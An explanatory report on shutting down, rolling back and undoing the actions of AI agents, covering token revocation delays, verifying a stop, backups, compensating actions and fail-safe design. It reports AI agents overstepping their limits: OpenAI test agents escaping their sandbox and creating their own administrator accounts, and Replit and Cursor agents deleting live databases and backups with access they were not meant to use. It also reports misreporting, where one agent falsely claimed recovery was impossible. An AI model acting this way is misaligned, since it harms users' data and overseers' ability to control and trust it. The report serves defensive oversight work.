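Revoking an agent's credentials takes away its power to act, even if part of it is still running. NHI Management Group, an industry group that deals with the identities of software and AI agents, advises teams to revoke the agent's token first, then disable the connection to the tool, and then end any other sessions that grew out of the agent's identity. The last step is easy to forget. A session that the agent opened in another system may remain valid after the original credentials are revoked. The group says many security teams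 find leftover access only after an agent has used it to complete a second task, but it gives no figures.

Whether to revoke an agent's credentials or cancel its jobs first depends on the emergency. If the agent is fast and each action is harmful, it makes sense to revoke its credentials immediately. If an abrupt loss of access would leave payments half finished, it may be better to start by cancelling the jobs in an orderly way. Two people can also do both at once.

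Cutting off the agent's tools and network links provides a second barrier in case the revocation was incomplete or slow. Staff can disconnect the mailbox and the tenant database, then block the agent's machine from reaching other systems. They should keep any connection they need to stop and inspect the agent.

Preserving logs and state comes late in the list, but staff have to keep it in mind from the start because a hasty deletion at any point can destroy evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted on a forum in August 2026, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. The contractor should save the prompts, tool call records, memory, queue contents and the version of each part.

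Disabling an agent is usually safer than deleting it. When an administrator disables an agent in Microsoft Entra ID, the agent can no longer sign in, but its records remain available for investigation. Deleting a blueprint also removes every agent created from it, and the deletion becomes permanent after 30 days.

### How long revoked credentials keep working

Revoking a credential sounds immediate, but the effect can take minutes or hours. Microsoft's documentation makes it possible to see where the time goes.

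When an agent signs in through Entra ID, it receives an access token, a piece of data that it sends to the mailbox or another service with each request. If an administrator disables the account, Entra ID stops issuing new tokens, but a service that checks tokens without contacting Entra ID will keep accepting the old one until it expires.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a security blog post, reports that an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after its account is disabled. Suppose the charity's agent received a 90-minute token at 9:55 and the administrator disables its account at 10:00. The token could remain usable until 11:25. If the agent still has 200 tenants to email and sends four emails a minute, it would finish in 50 minutes, before the token expires.

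Microsoft has tried making tokens expire sooner, but says this made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now offers "continuous access evaluation", in which Entra ID notifies participating services when an administrator has disabled an account or revoked its access. Those services can then reject the account's tokens before they expire. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost at once, but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

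The system covers only some of the kinds of identity that agents use. It does not support guest accounts, which organisations often give to outside contractors. According to *Microsoft's Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, fast revocation for software identities works only on requests sent through Microsoft Graph, the common gateway to Microsoft's services, and developers have to opt in. It does not cover "managed identities", which Microsoft's cloud creates and manages for programs that run there.

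| What the agent is using | How long access may last after revocation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | Until it expires, typically 60 to 90 minutes |
| User account in a service with fast revocation | Usually moments, but up to 15 minutes |
| Software identity with fast revocation | Near-immediate through Microsoft Graph; elsewhere, until the token expires |
| Managed identity that has lost a group permission | Several hours, because the cloud stores its tokens for around 24 hours |
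| Session issued by another application | Until that application ends it or it expires |

An administrator can also flag an application as compromised, which triggers fast revocation of its access tokens. *Office 365 for IT Pros' Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that this works only if the tokens carry the right marker. Microsoft includes the marker in its own applications, but the article leaves open whether other companies will do the same.

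Tokens can last up to 28 hours in sessions that support fast revocation, because Microsoft relies on messages about important events, rather than token expiry, to end access. *Office 365 for IT Pros' Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a revocation message failed to arrive, a 28-hour token could outlast an ordinary one by more than a day.

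Changes to organisation-wide rules can take longer still. Changes to Conditional Access rules may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint, although Microsoft has reduced this to two hours in some cases. When a change is urgent, Microsoft advises administrators to also revoke the affected user's sessions directly.

Managed identities need different treatment because nobody can force their tokens to refresh early, according to *Microsoft's Managed identity best practice recommendations*. If the agent gets its permissions through a group, removing it from the group may have no effect for hours. Microsoft therefore recommends granting permissions directly to the identity when changes have to take effect quickly. The contractor has to make that choice while building the system, because learning of it during an emergency is of little use.

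Other applications may issue their own sessions, which Microsoft says Entra ID cannot directly revoke. An application might not check with Entra ID again while its session lasts. If the charity's agent has signed in to a separate tenancy system, the administrator has to end its session there too. Some organisations automate this step, but Microsoft's tool for it typically runs only every 20 to 40 minutes.

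These figures are for one identity provider, and delays will differ in other systems. The same problem arises wherever a service accepts a credential without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. It helps to also cut the tool or network link, which can stop the agent while services still accept an old token.

### Confirming the stop from outside

Feldgoise and colleagues advise anyone planning a shutdown order to ask how they will verify the result. The agent's own message that it has stopped is poor evidence. A control panel may be only slightly better, since it may show that someone gave the instruction rather than that the program stopped.

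Kubernetes normally waits for confirmation that a program has ended before it removes the program from its records, but an operator can force the deletion. *Kubernetes' Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that the system then clears the record immediately, whether or not it has killed the program. The manual warns that the program may continue to run indefinitely. The operator would then no longer see the program listed, even though it was still running.

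It is better to look where the agent's actions would appear. The caseworker can check the mail service for outgoing messages, and the contractor can check the tenant database for new changes and the provider's usage page for new requests. These records should come from systems the agent cannot edit. The contractor can also submit a harmless test job and check that the system refuses it.

A sign-in log may not show that an agent is still running. It records the agent's requests for new tokens, but an agent with a valid old token may not need a new one. The agent could keep sending emails from the mailbox for an hour without adding an entry to the log.

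How long to watch depends on the longest-lived credential and the next scheduled job. If a token can last 28 hours, ten minutes without activity is weak evidence that the system has stopped. A job that runs on the first of each month could go unnoticed for weeks. So the contractor also needs a list of every copy, schedule and credential, and should check each item separately. With a vendor's finished product, the charity can see its own mailbox and records but not the vendor's servers, so it has to ask the vendor whether any jobs remain there.

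### OpenAI's shutdown of a research model, July 2026

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to confirm that a model is off, even for the company that made it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

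OpenAI had already carried out a narrower stop on 5 July. Agents had compromised an internal service that supplied them with software packages, so staff took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service with new restrictions, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. The stop had briefly removed one tool but left the models available.

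The later shutdown was much broader:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | Staff finish blocking new runs of the test |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the model's family are shut down, and lock the model files |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
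| 29 July | Staff identify and shut down one more version from the same family |

The first runs were stopped more than five and a half hours after the alert. Staff spent part of that time working out what the alert meant, since they did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face. Stopping the runs ended the work in progress, but people could still start the test until the following day, and other work was using the same family of models.

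In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves. Revoking only the credentials that OpenAI had issued would have left those accounts in place. OpenAI now recommends assuming that models may attack the environment that controls them, and using several independent safeguards.

The version that staff found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. They found it six days after the report that all the family's workloads were shut down, and four days after the wider stop. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may help explain why it escaped notice, since a team looking for unusually busy machines can easily miss a copy that receives few requests.

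OpenAI had specialist staff, outside security advisers and full control of its own models, but still took ten days from the first alert to find this copy. The charity has far fewer copies to count, but it can't search its provider's computers for them. OpenAI has since drawn up rules on who must pause suspicious activity. It also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which makes it harder for anyone to restart one by mistake.

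## How shutdown and rollback differ, and what neither repairs

A caseworker can shut an agent down knowing only that something is seriously wrong and how to reach the switch. A contractor who wants to roll it back also needs a working earlier version and good reason to think a recent change caused the fault. Most other differences between shutdown and rollback follow from this one.

| | Emergency shutdown | Rollback |
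|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed beforehand | Signs of serious trouble, and where every copy and credential is | A good earlier version, and reason to blame a recent change |
| Speed | Seconds for a prepared switch, longer if old tokens stay valid | Seconds if the old version is still running, otherwise twenty minutes to a day or more |
| Service left running | None from the stopped part, unless a fallback takes over | The older service, without its newer functions |
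| Evidence preserved | Good if staff disable the system and save its state; a sudden kill loses anything held only in working memory | Poorer, because the restored version starts writing to the same logs and records |
| Risk of the act itself | Half-finished work, and trouble for people who depended on the service | Mismatched parts, the return of old faults, and loss of data entered since the change |
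| Route back to normal | Someone finds the cause, decides that a restart is safe and restarts the system | Users already have a working service; the team repairs the newer version and releases it again |

The speeds overlap, but shutdown is usually quicker in practice because nobody has to finish a diagnosis first.

Sometimes a diagnosis would not help. According to tianpan.co, a provider may change the model behind an unchanged name. The contractor can then reinstall last week's release and still have the fault. Shutdown works here because it does not depend on the cause.

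A mistaken shutdown is also easier to notice than a mistaken rollback. If the caseworker stops an agent that was working properly, everyone soon notices that the emails have stopped, and she can turn it back on after someone has checked it. If the contractor restores the wrong version, the harm continues while the charity believes it has ended.

### Borderline cases

A rollback can look like a shutdown. Suppose the contractor has installed a feature flag that sends all questions to last year's model. This is a rollback, even though using it feels like throwing a switch, because an earlier version takes over the work and has to fit the current prompt and documents. tianpan.co recommends a flag that instead replaces the AI's answers with something fixed, such as a page of common questions or an ordinary keyword search. That is a shutdown with a fallback, and using it doesn't require knowing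 whether an older model was any better.

A provider might instead screen requests for dangerous content and hand the blocked ones to a weaker model. This is closer to the restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues proposed than to a shutdown or a rollback. The stronger model keeps running for everyone else, and the weaker model was never part of an earlier version of the charity's assistant. For the charity, though, it may be an unannounced change of version. A tenant who asks about a gas leak could get an answer from a model that the contractor has never tested, so the logs should record which model answered each question.

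Removing one tool, such as the mailbox, is a partial shutdown. It also creates a new combination of parts, which may behave unexpectedly. For example, if the prompt still contains an instruction to email the tenant, the agent may report sending an email that it could not send. tianpan.co suggests building separate switches for each function and each customer, so that when one office's document index is damaged, the other offices can keep using their assistant.

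For a serious fault, it is often best to shut the system down and then roll it back, so that the contractor can test an earlier version without any more wrong emails going out. If Knight Capital's technicians had disconnected their router from the market first, removing the new code would not have caused any extra orders.

### How delay adds to the harm

If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate, the total depends on how long it runs:

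Harm = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Detection time ends when someone notices the problem, decision time when someone chooses a remedy, and execution time when the remedy takes effect. Suppose the charity's agent sends 40 letters an hour demanding rent from tenants who have already paid. On a weekday, a caseworker notices after 3 hours. She needs 30 minutes to decide on a shutdown and 6 minutes to carry it out. For a rollback, the contractor needs 2 hours to diagnose the fault and 45 minutes to install the old version. If the fault starts on a Friday evening, nobody notices for 60 hours.

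| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, shutdown | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 144 |
| Weekday, rollback | 3 hours | 2 hours | 0.75 hours | 230 |
| Weekend, shutdown | 60 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 2,424 |
| Weekend, rollback | 60 hours | 2 hours | 0.75 hours | 2,510 |

Choosing shutdown over rollback saves 86 letters in both cases, which is 37% of the total on a weekday but only 3% over the weekend. Noticing the weekend fault after 3 hours would save 2,280 letters, about 26 times as many.

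*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a story in which two agents in a research system passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check looked normal, and the problem went undetected until someone opened a bill for $47,000. The story comes from another blog, so the details may be wrong. If the spending was steady, an extra hour spent deciding how to stop the agents would have added only about $180.

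The speed of the system also matters. According to tianpan.co, even a great team rarely gets from the first sign of trouble to flipping the switch in under five minutes, and the post recommends automatic switches that act in seconds. In five minutes, the charity's agent would send about three letters, while Knight's router, which made roughly 1,500 trades a second, would have made more than 400,000. An automatic stop is therefore much more valuable for a fast system, provided it can recognise the fault.

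The formula leaves out the value of the service, which keeps sending correct letters during a rollback but sends none during a shutdown. If the charity shuts the agent down on the weekday before starting the diagnosis and rollback, it sends 144 wrong letters and has no mailing service for 2.75 hours. The figure of 230 letters assumes that the rollback works on the first attempt.

### When a stop is worth its cost

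The caseworker can decide faster if someone has worked out in advance when a stop is worthwhile. A simple rule is to stop when:

p × H > C + R ÷ T

Here p is the probability of a real fault, H is the harm such a fault does per hour, C is the hourly cost of being without the service, R is the one-off cost of restarting, and T is the number of hours the charity expects the system to be off. Over those hours, leaving the agent running has an expected cost of p × H × T, while stopping it costs C × T + R. Dividing both by T gives the rule.

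Suppose each wrong letter costs the charity £10 in staff time to correct, so that H is £400. Doing the agent's work by hand costs £60 an hour, a restart costs £120, and the outage will probably last four hours. Stopping costs 60 + 120 ÷ 4 = £90 an hour. Since 90 ÷ 400 is 22.5%, the caseworker should stop the agent if she thinks a real fault is more likely than that. At 25%, stopping is the better choice, even though three out of four such stops would be false alarms.

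The rule is slightly biased towards leaving the agent on. It counts all the losses from stopping now, but if the fault is real, the charity will probably have to stop and restart the agent eventually and bear some of those losses anyway.

An expensive restart makes a short stop harder to justify. If a check takes only half an hour, the £120 restart cost adds £240 to the hourly cost of stopping, and the threshold rises to 75%. Disconnecting only the mailbox may solve this. If that costs the charity £15 an hour and almost nothing to reverse, the threshold falls to about 4%.

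The average cost of £10 a letter leaves out irreversible harm. Suppose one wrong letter in 500 leads a tenant to give up their home, and the charity values that loss at £50,000. The hourly harm rises by 40 × 50,000 ÷ 500 = £4,000, and the threshold drops to about 2%. The £50,000 is arbitrary, and many people would refuse to put a price on someone's home. Whatever the figure, the charity can send a delayed letter tomorrow but cannot take back one that a tenant has read. When an action could do serious and permanent harm, it is reasonable to stop on any credible suspicion, without doing this calculation.

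The estimates will often be poor, especially in the first few minutes. The threshold is 45% if the true harm is half the £400 estimate, and 11% if it is double. The caseworker only needs to know whether the probability is clearly above or below that range. Three complaints from tenants with receipts would put it well above. One odd sentence in a draft probably would not, and she could hold back that day's letters while someone checks.

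### Actions that stay done

After the weekday shutdown, 144 tenants still have a letter saying they owe rent. Shutdown and rollback change the AI system but not the letters it has already sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions partway through a task, separates an agent's "epistemic state", the information it has gathered, from the "world state", which is whatever its actions have changed outside it. Restoring an agent's memory from Monday's copy restores only its epistemic state.

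Deleting the charity's copy of a message doesn't change what the recipient has read. Recovering a payment takes a new transaction, which the payee or its bank may refuse. *NaSh* (2025), which describes an experimental command tool built on a language model, notes that cloud services may let a customer undo an action but not the charge for it. A deleted record can be restored only if a copy survives. People may also have acted on a wrong decision before anyone corrected it; for example, a tenant might have borrowed money to pay arrears that never existed.

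Having an "undo" command therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can undo an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of all edits may meet only the first requirement.

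They sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The examples here come from the charity.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a tenant's repair history | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft that has a saved earlier copy | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking a plumber who charges a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
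| Hard to recover | Changing who can open the tenant database | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a tenant's file to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Under their rules, deliberately sending content to an outsider counts as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. A person would therefore have to approve every rent letter. That might be tolerable for a batch of 40 letters, but it would remove much of the reason for using an agent that sends them all day.

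Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They labelled 333 of the tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57%, as irreversible. The labels are drafts they prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, he agreed with about half and moved 67 to a less reversible class. People who assume that an action can be undone may be too optimistic, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one reviewer, who also co-wrote the paper.

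The researchers also replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks to see how often an approval rule based on the classes would have interrupted them. The rule would have triggered 1,904 permission requests, about 1.6 per task. The replay could not measure how carefully a person would have read those requests.

### Backups and the Replit deletion

Backups are the usual remedy for deleted records. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose tools build software from users' descriptions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's access to the database.

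Shutting down the agent at that point would have prevented further damage but would not have recovered any records. Lemkin needed to restore the database to an earlier state, which Replit also calls a rollback. According to his posts, which LatestLY (2025) reproduced, he asked the agent about this and it replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. That was false, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

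It is unclear from Fortune's report whether the agent made up its answer or had no information about the recovery function. Either way, someone in Lemkin's position should check with the company that stores the data before giving up on recovering it. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A charity that believed such an answer might start re-entering records by hand and overwrite data that it could have recovered.

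Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery functions and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

In the Replit case the agent had not touched the earlier copies, but in April 2026 another agent deleted a company's backups along with its live data. The company, PocketOS, makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes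 company database in nine seconds*.

Railway's own account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent deleted the database without being told to. While working on an unrelated task, it found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the entire Railway account, and used it. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions sent by software took effect at once. Railway had already explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to another customer who lost data on 13 April.

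Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that the command had made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Crane had been too pessimistic in thinking the backups were gone, but he could not reach them himself, and his customers had to wait for Railway.

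Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience that February. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped his online course platform, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. His hosting company, Amazon Web Services, recovered the database in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a more expensive support plan.

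Both men got their data back because someone else held a copy that the agent could not reach. But in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a live system with a test system and destroyed a database, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). A charity should therefore ask its vendor whether the account the agent uses can also delete the backups. If it can, the charity needs another copy under a different account, and someone should try restoring from that copy before an emergency.

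Restoring a backup can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit from another person, and then restored the whole file from the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight tests, this also erased the person's edit. A more selective method, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

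They found the same problem in a small database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the table was then deleted. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that it was back to normal would have passed even though the new row was gone. For the charity, restoring Friday's tenant records on Monday could erase every repair request from the weekend, unless the contractor exports those first.

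### Delaying actions and checking them together

Cancelling a pending action is easier than undoing a completed one. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) began holding deletions made by software for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Anyone with access can cancel the deletion during that time.

A delay helps only if it is longer than the time people take to detect the problem and act. Suppose the charity holds every letter for four hours. On the weekday, the caseworker stops the agent after 3.6 hours, when all 144 wrong letters are still in the queue and she can cancel them. After the weekend, she can cancel only the most recent 160, because the other 2,264 have already gone out. Railway's 48-hour window would also be too short for a fault that took 60 hours to detect. The delay also makes every correct letter four hours late, which matters little for a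 rent reminder but is unacceptable for a warning about a gas leak.

Databases have long used a stricter method, the transaction, in which a group of changes takes effect only if all of them succeed. Otherwise the database discards them all. If the charity moves £50 from one rent account to another in a transaction, the money cannot leave the first account without reaching the second.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) adapts this idea to agents. The system lets an agent change files in a separate working copy and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the file changes and outgoing actions together, then either saves the changes and releases the actions or discards both.

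Checking a whole task can reveal problems that no single step would. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent investigating a service failure reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they may send the password to people who should not have it. The researchers tested 45 risky tasks of this kind, and without protection the agent broke the rules in all of them. Methods modelled on existing defences caught 14 before any harm was done, and Cordon caught all 45. The researchers designed both Cordon and the tests, so Cordon would probably do worse in everyday use.

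Cordon can also discard only what it still controls, so it cannot take back a message it has released. A check before release can still miss a mistake. If the rent records wrongly show that a tenant has not paid, the letter will look correct at every step.

To go further, the outside services would have to change. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that they should accept a label for each agent task and be able to reverse everything done under it. NaSh proposes that every service return an "undo context" with each action, stating whether the customer can reverse it and by when. If a task uses several services, the earliest deadline applies to the whole task. An agent that books a hotel with free cancellation until Friday and a train with free cancellation until noon today would have until noon today to undo the trip. These are proposals, and a small charity cannot make its bank or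 its mail company adopt them.

### Compensating actions

When nobody can reverse an action, a new one may offset it, such as a refund or a correction letter. Engineers call this a compensating action. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long database transaction into a series of short steps, which they called a saga, and giving each step a second operation that could offset it.

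In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a version for AI agents. It keeps a log of every tool call and a list of actions paired with their reversals, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The system first retries the car booking and then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation number from each original booking. It works backwards through the log because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

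Ordinary software carries out the cancellations. In some earlier systems, a language model works out what to undo, and Perera and colleagues warn that it may invent a step or choose the wrong one. They report that on complex problems their method was 1.5 to 8 or more times better in both speed and the amount of text the model had to process.

It has a serious gap, however. If the system cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This is correct for a tool that looks up train times but wrong for one that emails tenants. The paper acknowledges that this simplification needs more work. The process also starts only when something detects a failure, and a wrong letter may not count as a failure if the mail service delivers it without an error.

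Other researchers have pointed out general limits of compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensation becomes difficult when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's step may disturb what another has built on it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to supervise agents that operate ordinary computer programs, recommends that before users press "undo", they be shown which steps the system cannot offset, because they may otherwise believe that everything is back as it was. *Always-On Agents* warns against counting a corrected memory and a reversed payment as the same kind of rollback.

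For the charity, compensation is mostly manual work. Staff first need a reliable list of who received a wrong letter, which is one reason to save the logs during a shutdown. They also have to separate the tenants who had paid from those who owe rent, because a blanket apology would give the second group false information. If checking each case and writing a correction takes ten minutes, 144 letters would take 24 hours. The 2,424 letters from the weekend would take 404 hours, or nearly eleven weeks for one full-time employee.

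A correction letter also does not undo all the consequences of the mistake. The tenant who borrowed money to pay arrears they did not owe is still paying interest on the loan, and the charity will learn of this only if it asks.

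## When switching off causes harm, and what must take over

The caseworker could safely halt the rent letters because a reminder can wait a day. But stopping a system that people depend on from minute to minute can hurt someone.

A stopped system is in a safe state when it causes no further harm and stopping it endangers nobody. Suppose the charity's assistant also takes reports of gas leaks. Once the contractor has switched it off, it can't give wrong advice, but a tenant's message about a smell of gas may go unread. The assistant is in a safe state only if its page shows the emergency number or somebody is reading the messages. The person reading them is a fallback, which is the term for the people, procedure or simpler system that takes over the work after a stop.

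The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Whether a state is safe depends as much on the system's surroundings as on the system itself.

### Why a process plant needs an orderly stop

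An escalator slows gradually in an ordinary stop, but an emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders. A chemical plant is much harder to stop safely because, as Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control.

When two chemicals react in a stirred tank and give off heat, pumped water can keep the temperature steady by carrying the heat away as fast as the reaction produces it. If someone notices a small leak and cuts all power to the site, the pumps and stirrer stop, but the chemicals already in the tank keep reacting.

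Suppose the temperature starts to climb by 1.5°C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise, so the first ten degrees take nearly five minutes, the next ten about two and a half, and the ten after that just over one. Pressure also rises until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts, and the emergency stop has then caused a far bigger release than the leak did.

A safer sequence is to stop adding chemicals, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, lower the pressure, and only then cut the power. Sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses its limit, so plants don't rely on operators alone, and relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Because the power may also fail by accident, engineers commonly design the shutdown equipment so that losing power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

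Some AI systems control processes that need to keep running. If an agent runs the heating in the charity's sheltered housing and has just turned it down for the night, revoking its credentials at 2 a.m. in January could leave the radiators cold. The thermostats need a fixed setting to return to when they lose contact with the agent. Perez imagines a larger case, in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and people could be short of water for days.

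### Driverless taxis that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited.

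The Voice of San Francisco, citing Waymo's figures, reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area among just over 800 cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

Nobody had ordered a shutdown at that point. Each car's precaution would have been sensible for a single car on a normal day, but hundreds of cars doing the same thing on blacked-out streets created a hazard. Some blocked one another, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

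When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Under J3016, a standard that sorts automated driving into levels, a level 4 car must reach this condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the term needs a minimum standard. He thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

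Waymo later stopped the fleet in a more orderly way by pausing the service, directing cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to its depots in waves. It waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, which was reasonable, but the delay left more cars on the road as conditions worsened.

A failure in Wuhan, China, involved fewer cars but put passengers in more obvious danger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 taxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped, according to AP (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic on both sides. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. One passenger was stuck for almost two hours, according to *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng.

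The commentary attributes the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. That is plausible, but Baidu had still not published the cause when the Chinese outlet FintecDaily (2026) reported in September that a limited service had returned after four months. A draft national standard would require such cars to use their own equipment to handle a lost connection, rather than rely on remote staff. Similarly, any system that may have to stop because a link has failed must be able to reach its safe state without that link.

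Waymo's next large stop in San Francisco went better. A storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m., saying it had already tracked the weather and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), but reducing the fleet early leaves fewer cars on the road that can block a flooded junction.

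### Fail-closed and fail-open

When an AI system stands between a request and its result, its designers have to decide what happens to requests while it is off. A fail-closed design blocks them, while a fail-open design lets them through unchecked. The choice is often less clear for AI tools than for electric locks, which in a power cut should stay locked on a bank vault but release on a fire exit.

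Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks 10,000 payments an hour. Ten of them are fraudulent, averaging £500 each, and the filter normally catches eight. If it fails open, letting every payment through, criminals gain an extra £4,000 an hour and have a reason to try to crash it. If it fails closed, holding every payment, the bank delays 9,990 honest payments an hour, including wages and rent. The bank might instead release small payments to familiar recipients and have staff check the rest. But if that leaves 500 payments an hour to check and the staff can manage 60, the queue grows by 440 an hour.

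Failing closed and failing open are both dangerous for a triage tool, which sorts patients' messages by urgency. Suppose a clinic has 200 messages on Monday morning, four of them urgent. If the tool fails closed, nobody sees any of them until it is working again. If it fails open, all 200 reach a nurse in no useful order. Reading 30 messages an hour, she needs six hours and 40 minutes to finish, so an urgent message waits more than three hours on average. The clinic needs a cruder way of sorting as a backup. It could ask patients with certain symptoms to telephone, or have the nurse first search the messages for phrases such as "chest pain".

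When a benefits office switches off an AI system that writes letters explaining decisions to claimants, it can either hold each decision until its letter is ready (failing closed) or let decisions take effect without an explanation (failing open). Holding a decision usually suits a claimant whose payments are about to be cut, since the old payments continue and the time to appeal doesn't run out unnoticed, but it harms someone waiting for a first payment. The office should therefore fail closed for reductions and fail open for new awards, sending a standard letter with each award.

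The default response to requests after shutdown may be hard to find in a product's settings, or the vendor may never have considered it. A deployer without engineers can still find out what it is by asking the vendor to switch the tool off during a quiet hour, then sending a few test requests.

### What happens to people when AI is withdrawn

All these fallbacks assume that people can still do the work, but a study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some reason to doubt it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) looked at four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths. After that, doctors used the AI on randomly chosen dates and worked without it on the others.

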